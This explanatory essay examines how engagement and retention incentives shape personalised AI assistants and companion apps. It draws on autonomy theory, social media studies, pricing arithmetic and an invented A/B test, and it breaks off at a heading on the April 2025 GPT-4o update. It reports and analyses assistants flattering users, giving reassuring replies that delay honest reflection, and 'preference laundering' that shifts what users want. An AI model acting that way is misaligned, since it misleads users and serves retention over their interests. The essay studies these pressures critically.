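# Engagement incentives presented as respect for user autonomy in personalised AI

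## What does it mean to say that engagement is disguised as respect for choice?

Personalisation means adapting a system's behaviour to one user, based on what that user says, chooses or has done before. Companies personalise both general AI assistants, which people use for work and advice, and companion apps, which are built for ongoing social, emotional or romantic conversation with an AI character. In both cases the company has a commercial interest in engagement (measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or sessions opened) and retention (the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month). Attachment, an emotional bond that makes the system's absence feel like a loss, can raise both. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for an opt-in assistant mode built for users' long-term well-being, and observe that usage-based pricing and retention targets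 reward continued interaction even when less would be better.

Some features that keep people coming back are also ones people ask for. A company can therefore describe offering them as respect for its users' choices, and a critic can answer that this description hides a business interest. The critic is making several accusations, which need different evidence and can be true or false independently of each other.

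Ruth, an invented user, is a bookkeeper who moved to a new town last spring. She talks to an AI assistant most evenings. One night she asks it to be warmer, to remember everything she tells it, and to write to her first now and then.

The company could have built the assistant to respond in any of four ways. It could comply, and the first message would arrive the next morning. It could comply but also tell her what the memory holds, what triggers a message and how the company gains when she replies, and give her one switch that undoes all of it. It could ask what she hopes the messages will do for her, then leave the decision to her. Or it could refuse.

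Ruth's three requests affect different things. Warmth changes the system's tone, memory changes what the company holds about her, and unprompted messages let the company, rather than Ruth, decide when to start a conversation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) lists tone among the things a system may clearly adapt to the user, and emotionally charged contexts among those that call for transparency, user control and a way to contest what the system has learned. Ruth's request for warmth falls into both categories, because it concerns tone and she made it on a lonely evening.

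According to Anderson and colleagues, today's assistants mostly settle such cases by complying unless a safety rule prevents it, so that autonomy is "reduced to deference". They propose supported agency instead, in which the user stays in control but the assistant may challenge her, ask for a justification or point out a trade-off. On this view, the assistant can respect Ruth by questioning her, provided she can overrule it. Whether they are right depends on what autonomy is.

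### Autonomy and paternalism

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as Ruth's desire to open the app. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. He distinguishes these volitions from other second-order desires because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In his example, a physician who treats addicts would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug.

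He then compares three addicts, none of whom can avoid taking the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to be moved by. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. A record of their doses would not distinguish them. Nothing in Ruth's story suggests that she is unable to resist, as the addicts are, but the company's logs have the same limitation. They will show a reply whether she answers the assistant's message gladly, answers it while wishing she had gone to bed, or answers it without ever having considered the matter.

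Granting Ruth's request therefore adds to her freedom of action, which is freedom to do what she wants, but leaves open whether she has the will she wants. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that if another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible, just as two people may each flick a switch at the same moment and turn on one light. Similarly, it can be true both that Ruth wanted what she asked for and that the company is answerable for having produced the want.

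Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, requires more. On his account, people are autonomous only when they reflect critically on the influences that motivate them and identify with those influences, and this identification must meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his requirement that nothing influence the process so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual", which most obviously excludes hidden manipulation.

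Both accounts are disputed. Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. The regress objection is that if a desire needs approval from a higher desire, the higher one would seem to need approval too. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. *Disputing Autonomy* objects that theories of this kind treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is a practical and normative one, and so fit badly with how people actually claim autonomy, contest it and resolve the contest. That objection has some force when a company and its critics are arguing over Ruth.

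Still, autonomy can usefully be defined as governing one's own life by reasons and desires one would stand by on reflection. It need not be all or nothing. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general even if some of them can't control their smoking. So one can doubt whether a single habit of Ruth's is autonomous without doubting her competence to run her life.

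Paternalism is limiting or steering a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Dworkin, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions there. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does Z without Y's consent;
3. X does Z only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

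If the company refuses Ruth for her own good, it seems to meet all three conditions, although the one about interference is arguable. Dworkin gives the hard case of a father who does not trust one child with money and puts another child in charge of that child's share. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and it is unclear whether the father interfered with anything. Similarly, Ruth may have no claim to a feature that the company never sold her. If the company refuses because it fears a lawsuit, it is protecting itself, which is not paternalism.

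Questioning her is closer to soft paternalism. The standard case is John Stuart Mill's traveller about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist stops him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and lets him cross if he does. Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with badly chosen means, from strong paternalism, which interferes with ends. If Ruth wants the messages in order to feel less alone, and they leave her lonelier, a weak paternalist has an argument for intervening. If she just likes getting them, only a strong paternalist would overrule her.

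If the company times its messages to raise retention, this is not paternalism either, because nobody is doing it for Ruth's good. The usual arguments against paternalism are objections to overruling her for her own good, so a company cannot cite them to justify steering her for its own benefit.

### What Ruth wants, in three senses

A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does. Ruth replies to nine messages in ten, so the company infers that she wants them. A stated preference is what she says she wants, either in answer to a question or, as here, in a request. Reflective endorsement is the approval she would give to her own use after informed and unhurried thought, for example on a free Sunday with a month's record of her evenings and a plain account of what triggers the messages.

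These can differ from one another in any direction. Ruth might ask for messages and then ignore them. Reflection does not always favour less use, either. She might tell a friend that the assistant wastes her time and then, on that Sunday, decide that those conversations were the best hours of her week.

Gârbacea, who argues for personalisation, considers the objection that people's stated preferences often contradict their revealed ones. She replies that this instability calls for better models of preference. A taste for a certain communication style, she says, is fairly stable, while urgency or tolerance for risk properly varies with the situation. She also holds that a system can learn "meta-preferences", such as the wish not to end up in a filter bubble, where people see only what they already believe. A meta-preference is more or less what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, so a company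 could in principle ask users about it.

Reflective endorsement is harder to establish because it is hypothetical and no log records it. The company and the critic may disagree about whether Ruth would approve of her evenings if she thought about them, but both are guessing until someone gives her the information and time to consider the question and asks her.

### The charge of disguise

With these terms in place, the charge comes down to three claims:

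1. The product is permissive, meaning that the company grants what users request, with few limits or objections.
2. The company justifies this permissiveness by appeal to user choice.
3. Revenue explains where the company applies it.

Engagement is disguised as respect for choice only if revenue helps explain where a company is permissive and where it is not. A company that is permissive and cites respect for choice as its reason may simply be doing what it professes. Suppose Ruth makes three further requests: no messages after ten at night, a hard stop after half an hour, and a copy of everything the assistant remembers in a form she can take to a competitor. These are as much her choices as the earlier requests were. If the company supplies warmth at once but never builds the half-hour stop, respect for choice cannot be the whole explanation, since it would have covered both. If the company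 grants all six requests, revenue explains rather little. A mixed record can also have innocent causes, since some features are hard to build and some have hardly any takers. It takes proper tests, rather than one example, to tell these explanations apart.

Even if revenue does explain the pattern, the people in the company may have been thinking at least three different things. They may have used choice as a pretext, talking about it because it sounds better than retention, which was their real aim. They may have had mixed motives, caring about both but mentioning only choice. Or they may have made an honest error, sincerely but mistakenly believing that requests and habits show what users value.

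Only pretext is disguise in the strict sense. When motives are mixed, the company's account is incomplete, and it may be hard to tell which reason led to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism raises a similar puzzle, which it leaves unresolved, about a legislature that passes a rule for paternalistic reasons when non-paternalistic reasons would have been sufficient. A company might likewise grant Ruth's request because it is profitable, although respect for her choice would have been reason enough. People within a company may also have different motives. A designer may sincerely argue for a longer memory, while an executive picks that proposal from ten sincere ones because it raises retention. Revenue then explains the decision even though nobody has lied.

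### Motive and effect

Peter Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), gives an example of how motive affects resentment. If someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if the person did it out of contempt, but he will not resent it in the same way. A person who benefits from another's goodwill likewise has a reason for gratitude that they would not have if the same benefit were a side effect of some other plan.

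The motive, then, matters to how Ruth should regard the company and what she can expect from it if her interests conflict with its revenue. Whether the company respects her autonomy depends instead on what it told her, whether she can undo the change, how it influenced her, and whether she would stand by the desire it is serving. A profitable policy can meet all four tests. Suppose the company grants her requests, explains them, provides the switch and asks her again after a month. If Ruth thinks it over, keeps everything on and pays for years, the company earns money from her because the product suits her.

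A sincere policy of respecting choice can also fail. A firm's staff might truly believe in user choice, set no retention target, and grant every request immediately. Their software learns from past replies that Ruth answers most readily when she is low, and starts sending messages at those times. Nobody thinks to tell her. Her growing wish for the messages then has a source hidden from her, which is the kind of influence Dworkin's procedural constraints seem designed to exclude.

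Disclosure does not fully remove a further difficulty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines autonomy as a capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them when there is reason to, and act on those one endorses. A company that satisfies Ruth's present preferences helps her act on them, but this does not in itself help her assess or revise them. Gârbacea worries that a system that fits current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider them. She also describes "preference laundering", in which prolonged interaction shifts what users want towards the system's own objectives, so the system appears to serve wishes that it has shaped.

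Anderson and colleagues give an example of how this could go unnoticed. A user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, but over several weeks the replies can delay an honest look at the situation. An evaluation that scores one turn at a time will never detect that harm.

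If Ruth's evenings with the assistant have partly formed the standards she uses to judge those evenings, her approval of them is weaker evidence than it looks, even when she gives it freely and controls the switch. Influence alone cannot be the fault, since friends, jobs and new towns also change people's desires, and Gârbacea points out that a uniform assistant imposes the majority's norms. Both papers are position papers, and on this point they argue from what could happen rather than from measured changes in what users want.

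## What did social media show about engagement and what people want?

When a company counts Ruth's replies and concludes that she wants its messages, it makes the same inference that social media companies have made about billions of people. Researchers have tested that inference by comparing what people do on social media with what they say they want, what they would choose in advance, and what they would pay to change.

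### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the list of posts, videos or other items that appears when someone opens a social media app. Many platforms used to put the newest items first. Most large ones now rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

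For each item it could show, social media ranking software estimates from past behaviour how likely the user is to click, reply or share, and how long the user will look at it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight set by the company, adds up the results, and puts the items with the highest totals first. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms to this sum, including penalties for spam and other low-quality items.

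Suppose the top of Ruth's feed could hold either a friend's photos of her new kitchen or a quarrel about parking in the town. In this invented example, a click is worth one point, a reply ten points, and each second of viewing 0.01 points. For the photos, the software estimates a 30 percent chance of a click, a 2 percent chance of a reply, and ten seconds of viewing, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. For the quarrel, it estimates 20 percent, 12 percent and forty seconds, which gives 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.8, so the quarrel goes first. Ruth may reply to the quarrel and still wish she had seen the photos, but the score doesn't measure that.

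Twitter's software worked in much this way in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

Companies judge changes to the ranking with A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. A test before a launch typically runs for one or two weeks and measures outcomes such as clicks and impressions (the number of items shown). Teams may also have goals for the next six to twelve months, and they check progress by comparison with a group of users who have not received the new features. Companies would often like to know which ranking weights maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report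 that there is no agreed way to find out, because it would take many large, long experiments.

Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform longer. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over the next three months their time fell on average by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38 percent fewer items a day.

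These results support a simple defence of the practice, based on revealed preference. It holds that people choose whom to follow, what to open and when to stop, that the software only learns from those choices, and that if people spend more time with the ranked feed, they must prefer it. Critics have sometimes underestimated this argument. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, so at least some may have been looking for such videos. Many critics had supposed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to them step by step.

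Leaving a ranking setting alone is weak evidence of approval, even though a defender can say that users who dislike the ranking are free to change it. On most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. A 2021 Meta document that emerged in a court case compared two ways of offering users the option to hide like counts on posts. When users had to turn hiding on, 0.72 percent did so, compared with 35 percent who left it on when it was the default.

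Companies have also had their own evidence that people can engage with content they don't like. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

### Two selves in one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare inferring what users want from their engagement to hosting a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host may be right to conclude that the guest would like more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

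Their mathematical model assumes a company that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do, so it describes an honest error rather than a pretext. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the impulsive self likes the item on the screen, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

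Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The authors call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. They call this moreishness.

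A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user gains nothing from further items and loses W on each, but carries on until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Putting the two parts together gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

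Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is below zero, the reflective self keeps the app closed, and length and benefit are both zero.

Suppose Ruth uses a video app with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The company tries increasingly moreish videos that are otherwise no better or worse.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
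| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth's viewing almost doubles, which the company takes for success, but she loses nine tenths of her benefit. If moreishness rose to 0.92, she would watch 21.5 videos on average and be worse off than if she had done something else, so she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user's benefit reaches zero.

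If the company had instead raised q to about 0.947 and left p at zero, Ruth would again have watched 19 videos on average, but her benefit would have been 19 rather than 1. The model's main conclusion is that a company cannot tell from behaviour within a session whether longer use comes from content that holds people's considered interest or from content that hooks them.

Moreishness is not always bad, since people may also value the things that hook them. If every increase in p raised the value of a video by the same amount, so that v = 2 + p, Ruth's benefit would rise from 10 to about 14.7 as p reached 0.68. Up to that point, a company that pursued engagement would also be making her better off. Her benefit would then fall, reaching zero at a p of about 0.95, when she would be watching 29 or 30 videos.

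The general result is that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. Maximising engagement does nearly as well for users as maximising their benefit if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the items have about the same value.

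The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, although Ruth might side with her impulses on a free Sunday. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that today's use doesn't change tomorrow's desires. Experiments are needed to find out how far people's use departs from what they want.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

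Milli and colleagues compared revealed and stated preferences directly. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue.

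Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers commonly call effects below 0.2 small.) But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets.

The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading them, but also happier. The only main hypothesis the data did not support was that the ranking would make readers feel better overall. The researchers had expected this because companies test for retention and people presumably return to things they enjoy.

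Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time with the engagement-ranked feed, and survey respondents slightly preferred its tweets overall. It would therefore be wrong to claim that people disliked the feed as a whole. On politics, however, the ranking gave users more of something they said they wanted less.

A feed built from stated preferences would also have problems. The researchers simulated one by taking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the engagement feed, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People also rated each tweet with a quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent", which is not the unhurried judgement that reflective endorsement requires.

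The audit studied Twitter at one point in time. The platform has since changed its name, and its owner's priorities may have changed too. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison with followed accounts is imperfect, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so even the chronological feed is partly a product of the ranking.

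### Limits that people set for themselves

People can say what they want with little effort, so in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) instead let participants restrict their own future use and observed whether they did. They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

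In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that measured their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 minutes less a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks, and for 12 minutes less a day over the three weeks after that.

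To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the following day. Once a participant reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, usually with no immediate way around it. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. The whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

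This is hard to reconcile with the idea that use simply reveals what people want, because someone who wanted every minute they spent would have no reason to pay for a limit. The limits are also better evidence than survey complaints, because participants had to live with them. However, the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they had described as ideal, and they expect the feature would have had less effect without this guidance.

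From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps for 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31 percent. The experiment measured a reduction of 22 minutes from limits. The rest comes from an economic model in which using the apps less today weakens the habit and so further reduces use in the long run. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds, though most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried made it larger.

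An average also hides large differences between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. The company's inference from behaviour was therefore roughly right for many people, but wrong by more than an hour and a half a day for others.

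Overuse also doesn't mean that a product does more harm than good. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. By comparison, it cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Ruth could spend an hour too long on an app every evening and still be better off with it.

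Effects on well-being were also modest. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, while happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change detectably. The limits had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. A 2025 study by some of the same economists found that staying off Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

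The experiment used volunteers and took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms. The brief reports that adjusting the sample to match the American population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it offers no new measurement of today's feeds. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms, but Allcott and colleagues still regard distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones as an open research problem. They suggest asking what people would choose in advance. By this test, a feature is addictive if people who know they will use it would rather not have it, and it may simply be good if they would allow themselves more of it.

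### Users who would rather nobody had the product

Even a person with perfect self-control may use a product while wishing it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this by asking more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September.

The researchers first found out how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then asked how much the student would need if all participating students at the university were also asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, they asked whether the student would like all of those accounts, including the student's own, to be deactivated, and how much the student would pay for that or need in compensation. The researchers told students that they would carry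 out the mass deactivation if they recruited two thirds of the university. Because the choices could have real consequences, students had a reason to answer truthfully.

| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
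| Share who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

A company could quote the answers in the top row in its defence. Students demanded money to give up the app, and on that measure 93 percent of TikTok users and 86 percent of Instagram users got positive value from their app. Yet the same students would, on average, have paid to be rid of the platform altogether. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. TikTok's own popularity makes it unpleasant to be absent when one's friends are on it.

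The researchers ran the same experiment on navigation and maps apps, where non-users miss little by being left out, to check whether the students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. The students placed a large positive value on the existence of those apps.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the direction of the result, because they come from students' expectations about four weeks without an app, and students put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at about 45 percent. Students who thought it more likely had an even more negative view of the platforms, so doubt about whether the offer was real probably did not produce the result. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the published version, also finds that welfare is positive on the standard measure but negative once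 harm to non-users is counted.

This is a different problem from the one in the model of two selves. A student could think carefully about TikTok, decide to stay, and stand by the decision, because being the only one to leave would be worse. On reflection, she would endorse using the app given that everybody else uses it. The researchers point out that this gives companies a reason to make it more unpleasant to go without a product, instead of making the product better. Their example is the green bubbles that show iPhone users when they are texting someone without an iPhone. A private assistant may be less prone to this trap, because Ruth talks to it alone and nobody else is left out.

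### When coming back is a sign of benefit

Companies can also observe whether people still use a product months or years later, and this evidence is more favourable to them. Cunningham and colleagues describe several cases in which a platform accepted less engagement at first to show people better content, and gained use in the long run.

In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count viewing time as well. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. YouTube also once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

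In an experiment, Facebook switched off some of its quality measures for a random group of users. The biggest change was to its penalties for clickbait and for websites that exist mainly to carry adverts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more items than other users, but after two years they were less active.

In both the tabloid and the clickbait cases, a test lasting the usual one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse content. A company that cares only about long-term use of its product therefore has some reason to look beyond clicks. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting users' survey answers, such as whether a post was worth their time, correlated with long-term retention. The reviewers knew of no clear public evidence for this, and the correlation did not hold for every survey question.

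The evidence comes largely from company staff, leaked documents and journalists' books, and companies may be more willing to discuss quality projects that succeeded. It also shows that better content increased use, but not that users were better off. Where platforms have measured well-being, changes to ranking have usually moved it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a large change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

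There is still a reason to trust retention more than session length. In the model of two selves, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but only the reflective self can decide to make one. Suppose Ruth has a neighbour with the same tastes but a better way to spend the evening, worth 1.2 per video compared with Ruth's 1. When moreishness is zero, they each watch ten videos. When it rises to 0.9, Ruth watches 19, but the neighbour expects to end up 2.8 worse off by visiting and stays away. The average session among people who still visit has nearly doubled, while total viewing has fallen from 20 videos to 19. A company that measured only minutes per visitor would see an improvement, and would have to count visitors as well to notice the problem.

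Retention and benefit therefore coincide only under certain conditions. First, people must decide to return. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded in a friend's message can start a session before the user has reflected on whether to begin one. Second, people must foresee what a visit will be like, and return for what it offers rather than from habit. Participants in the phone experiment repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4 percent, and the payments continued to affect their behaviour for weeks after they ended. Third, staying away must not leave people worse off merely because others stay. TikTok and Instagram did not meet this condition among the students.

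Even when all of this holds, a return visit shows only that the user expects the visit to be better than the alternative, not how much better. Ruth keeps opening the video app after her benefit has fallen from 10 to 1, and a record of her visits would look the same throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies also track how many people choose tools for controlling their own use. If more users add break reminders to their feeds as engagement rises, the company can infer that it is gaining engagement at their expense. Ruth's request for a hard stop after half an hour would be similar evidence if the company offered the stop and counted the people who chose it.

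## How does the pressure to keep users reach an AI assistant's behaviour?

Companies that make AI assistants measure engagement much as social media companies do, but they use the measurements to shape what the assistant writes rather than to choose which posts people see. The pressure to keep users can make an assistant clingy through ordinary decisions about how to charge, which metrics to track, which version to release and which replies to reward in training, without any manager ordering it.

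### What one more message is worth

How much a company gains when Ruth spends another evening with its assistant depends on how it makes money. If it sells advertising, it can show her more adverts the longer she stays, as on a social media feed, and so earn more. If she pays a flat subscription, the company receives the same fee however many messages she sends, and it has to pay for the computing power behind every reply.

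The cost of computing can lead a company to give up some engagement. Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In a study by its researchers, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), conversations were about 14 percent longer when the software chose the best-scoring of sixteen draft replies instead of four. But doubling the number of drafts doubled the computing cost, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3 percent. The researchers kept to four drafts in their later experiments.

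Under a flat fee, the cost of replies gives a company more reason to discourage long sessions than to discourage attachment. Its most profitable subscriber would be someone who is strongly attached to the assistant but rarely uses it. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, and each reply costs the company one cent. If there is a 20 percent chance each month that she cancels, she stays for five months on average, and the company makes $17 a month from her, or $85 in total. Now suppose a warmer assistant doubles her messages, which cuts the monthly profit to $14. If nothing else changes, the company makes only $70. If the warmth also halves her chance of cancelling, she stays for ten months on average and the company makes $140. The warmer assistant is more profitable as long as her monthly chance of cancelling falls below about 16.5 percent.

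A company can also charge for intimacy directly. Replika, a companion app that once ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging users to exchange erotic messages. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that distraught users then wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. When a company sells closeness as an extra, more attached customers are likely to pay more, and their payments can cover the cost of the additional conversation.

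Finally, a company may want users who cost it money and bring in none yet, because investors value it partly by how many people use it. According to Pulse 2.0's article *SpaceX*, disclosures before SpaceX's planned stock market listing showed that xAI's chatbot Grok had 117 million users, about 1.9 million of them paying for premium tiers, and that xAI lost roughly $6.4 billion in 2025. OpenAI's leaders told investors in early 2026 that they expected ChatGPT to have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, according to The Information. ChatGPT had 910 million at the time, and they had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025.

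### The number that managers watch

Revenue and valuations change too slowly to guide decisions about the next version of a model, so product teams watch measures of use instead. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers did not see why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to what is useful.

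Elon Musk preferred to measure use by time spent. In January 2024 he posted a graph of total seconds spent on X, his social media platform, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion (Robison, 2024). The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that he later championed a similar measure at xAI, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting as he pressed to make Grok more popular. Employees also described hearing users' lewd conversations with Grok while they worked to train it for such exchanges.

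Grok's features include an anime companion that will take part in sexual fantasies with some prodding. Big Technology reports that daily downloads of the app rose from about 500,000 in late December 2025 to nearly a million in early January, but other things also drew attention to Grok that winter, so the companion's effect on downloads is unclear. A team that measures success by seconds of use is rewarded for longer sessions, which are a weaker sign of benefit to users than return visits.

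### How a test picks a version

Users' reactions affect a model at two stages. During training, the model writes replies, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in that rule. After training, developers can run an A/B test on several candidate versions to see which one users like best or return to most.

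The second stage can favour flattery even if nobody used it in the first, as long as one candidate happens to flatter more than the others and people come back for it. Suppose Ruth wants to leave her job to become an independent bookkeeper, with two months of savings and no clients. She is one of 20,000 people whom a company splits equally between two versions of its assistant. In each group, 2,000 people have a seriously flawed plan, and the other 8,000 ask about things that both versions handle equally well.

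Version A points out the flaw in the plan 90 percent of the time, and version B does so 50 percent of the time. Otherwise, they praise the plan. Of the people told about the flaw, 45 percent return the following week, compared with 65 percent of those who receive praise and 60 percent of everyone else.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear about the flaw | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| People who receive praise instead | 200 | 1,000 |
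| Returning after hearing about the flaw | 810 | 450 |
| Returning after praise | 130 | 650 |
| Returning from the other 8,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| All returning users | 5,740 (57.4%) | 5,900 (59.0%) |

Version B wins the test. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap only about twice in a hundred tests, so the company's analysts would be right to call the result real. Thumbs-up ratings would probably be higher for version B too. Yet version B has left 800 more people unaware that their plans are flawed, which the test does not measure.

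A longer test might help. If Ruth's business fails after three months and she blames the assistant, she may cancel, and version B's lead could shrink or disappear, as short-term losses from better content did in some social media cases. But if she blames the local economy, or herself, she may keep using the assistant for comfort. Then no retention test of any length would expose the bad advice, and the company would have to check the advice directly, for instance by asking accountants to grade it.

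### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

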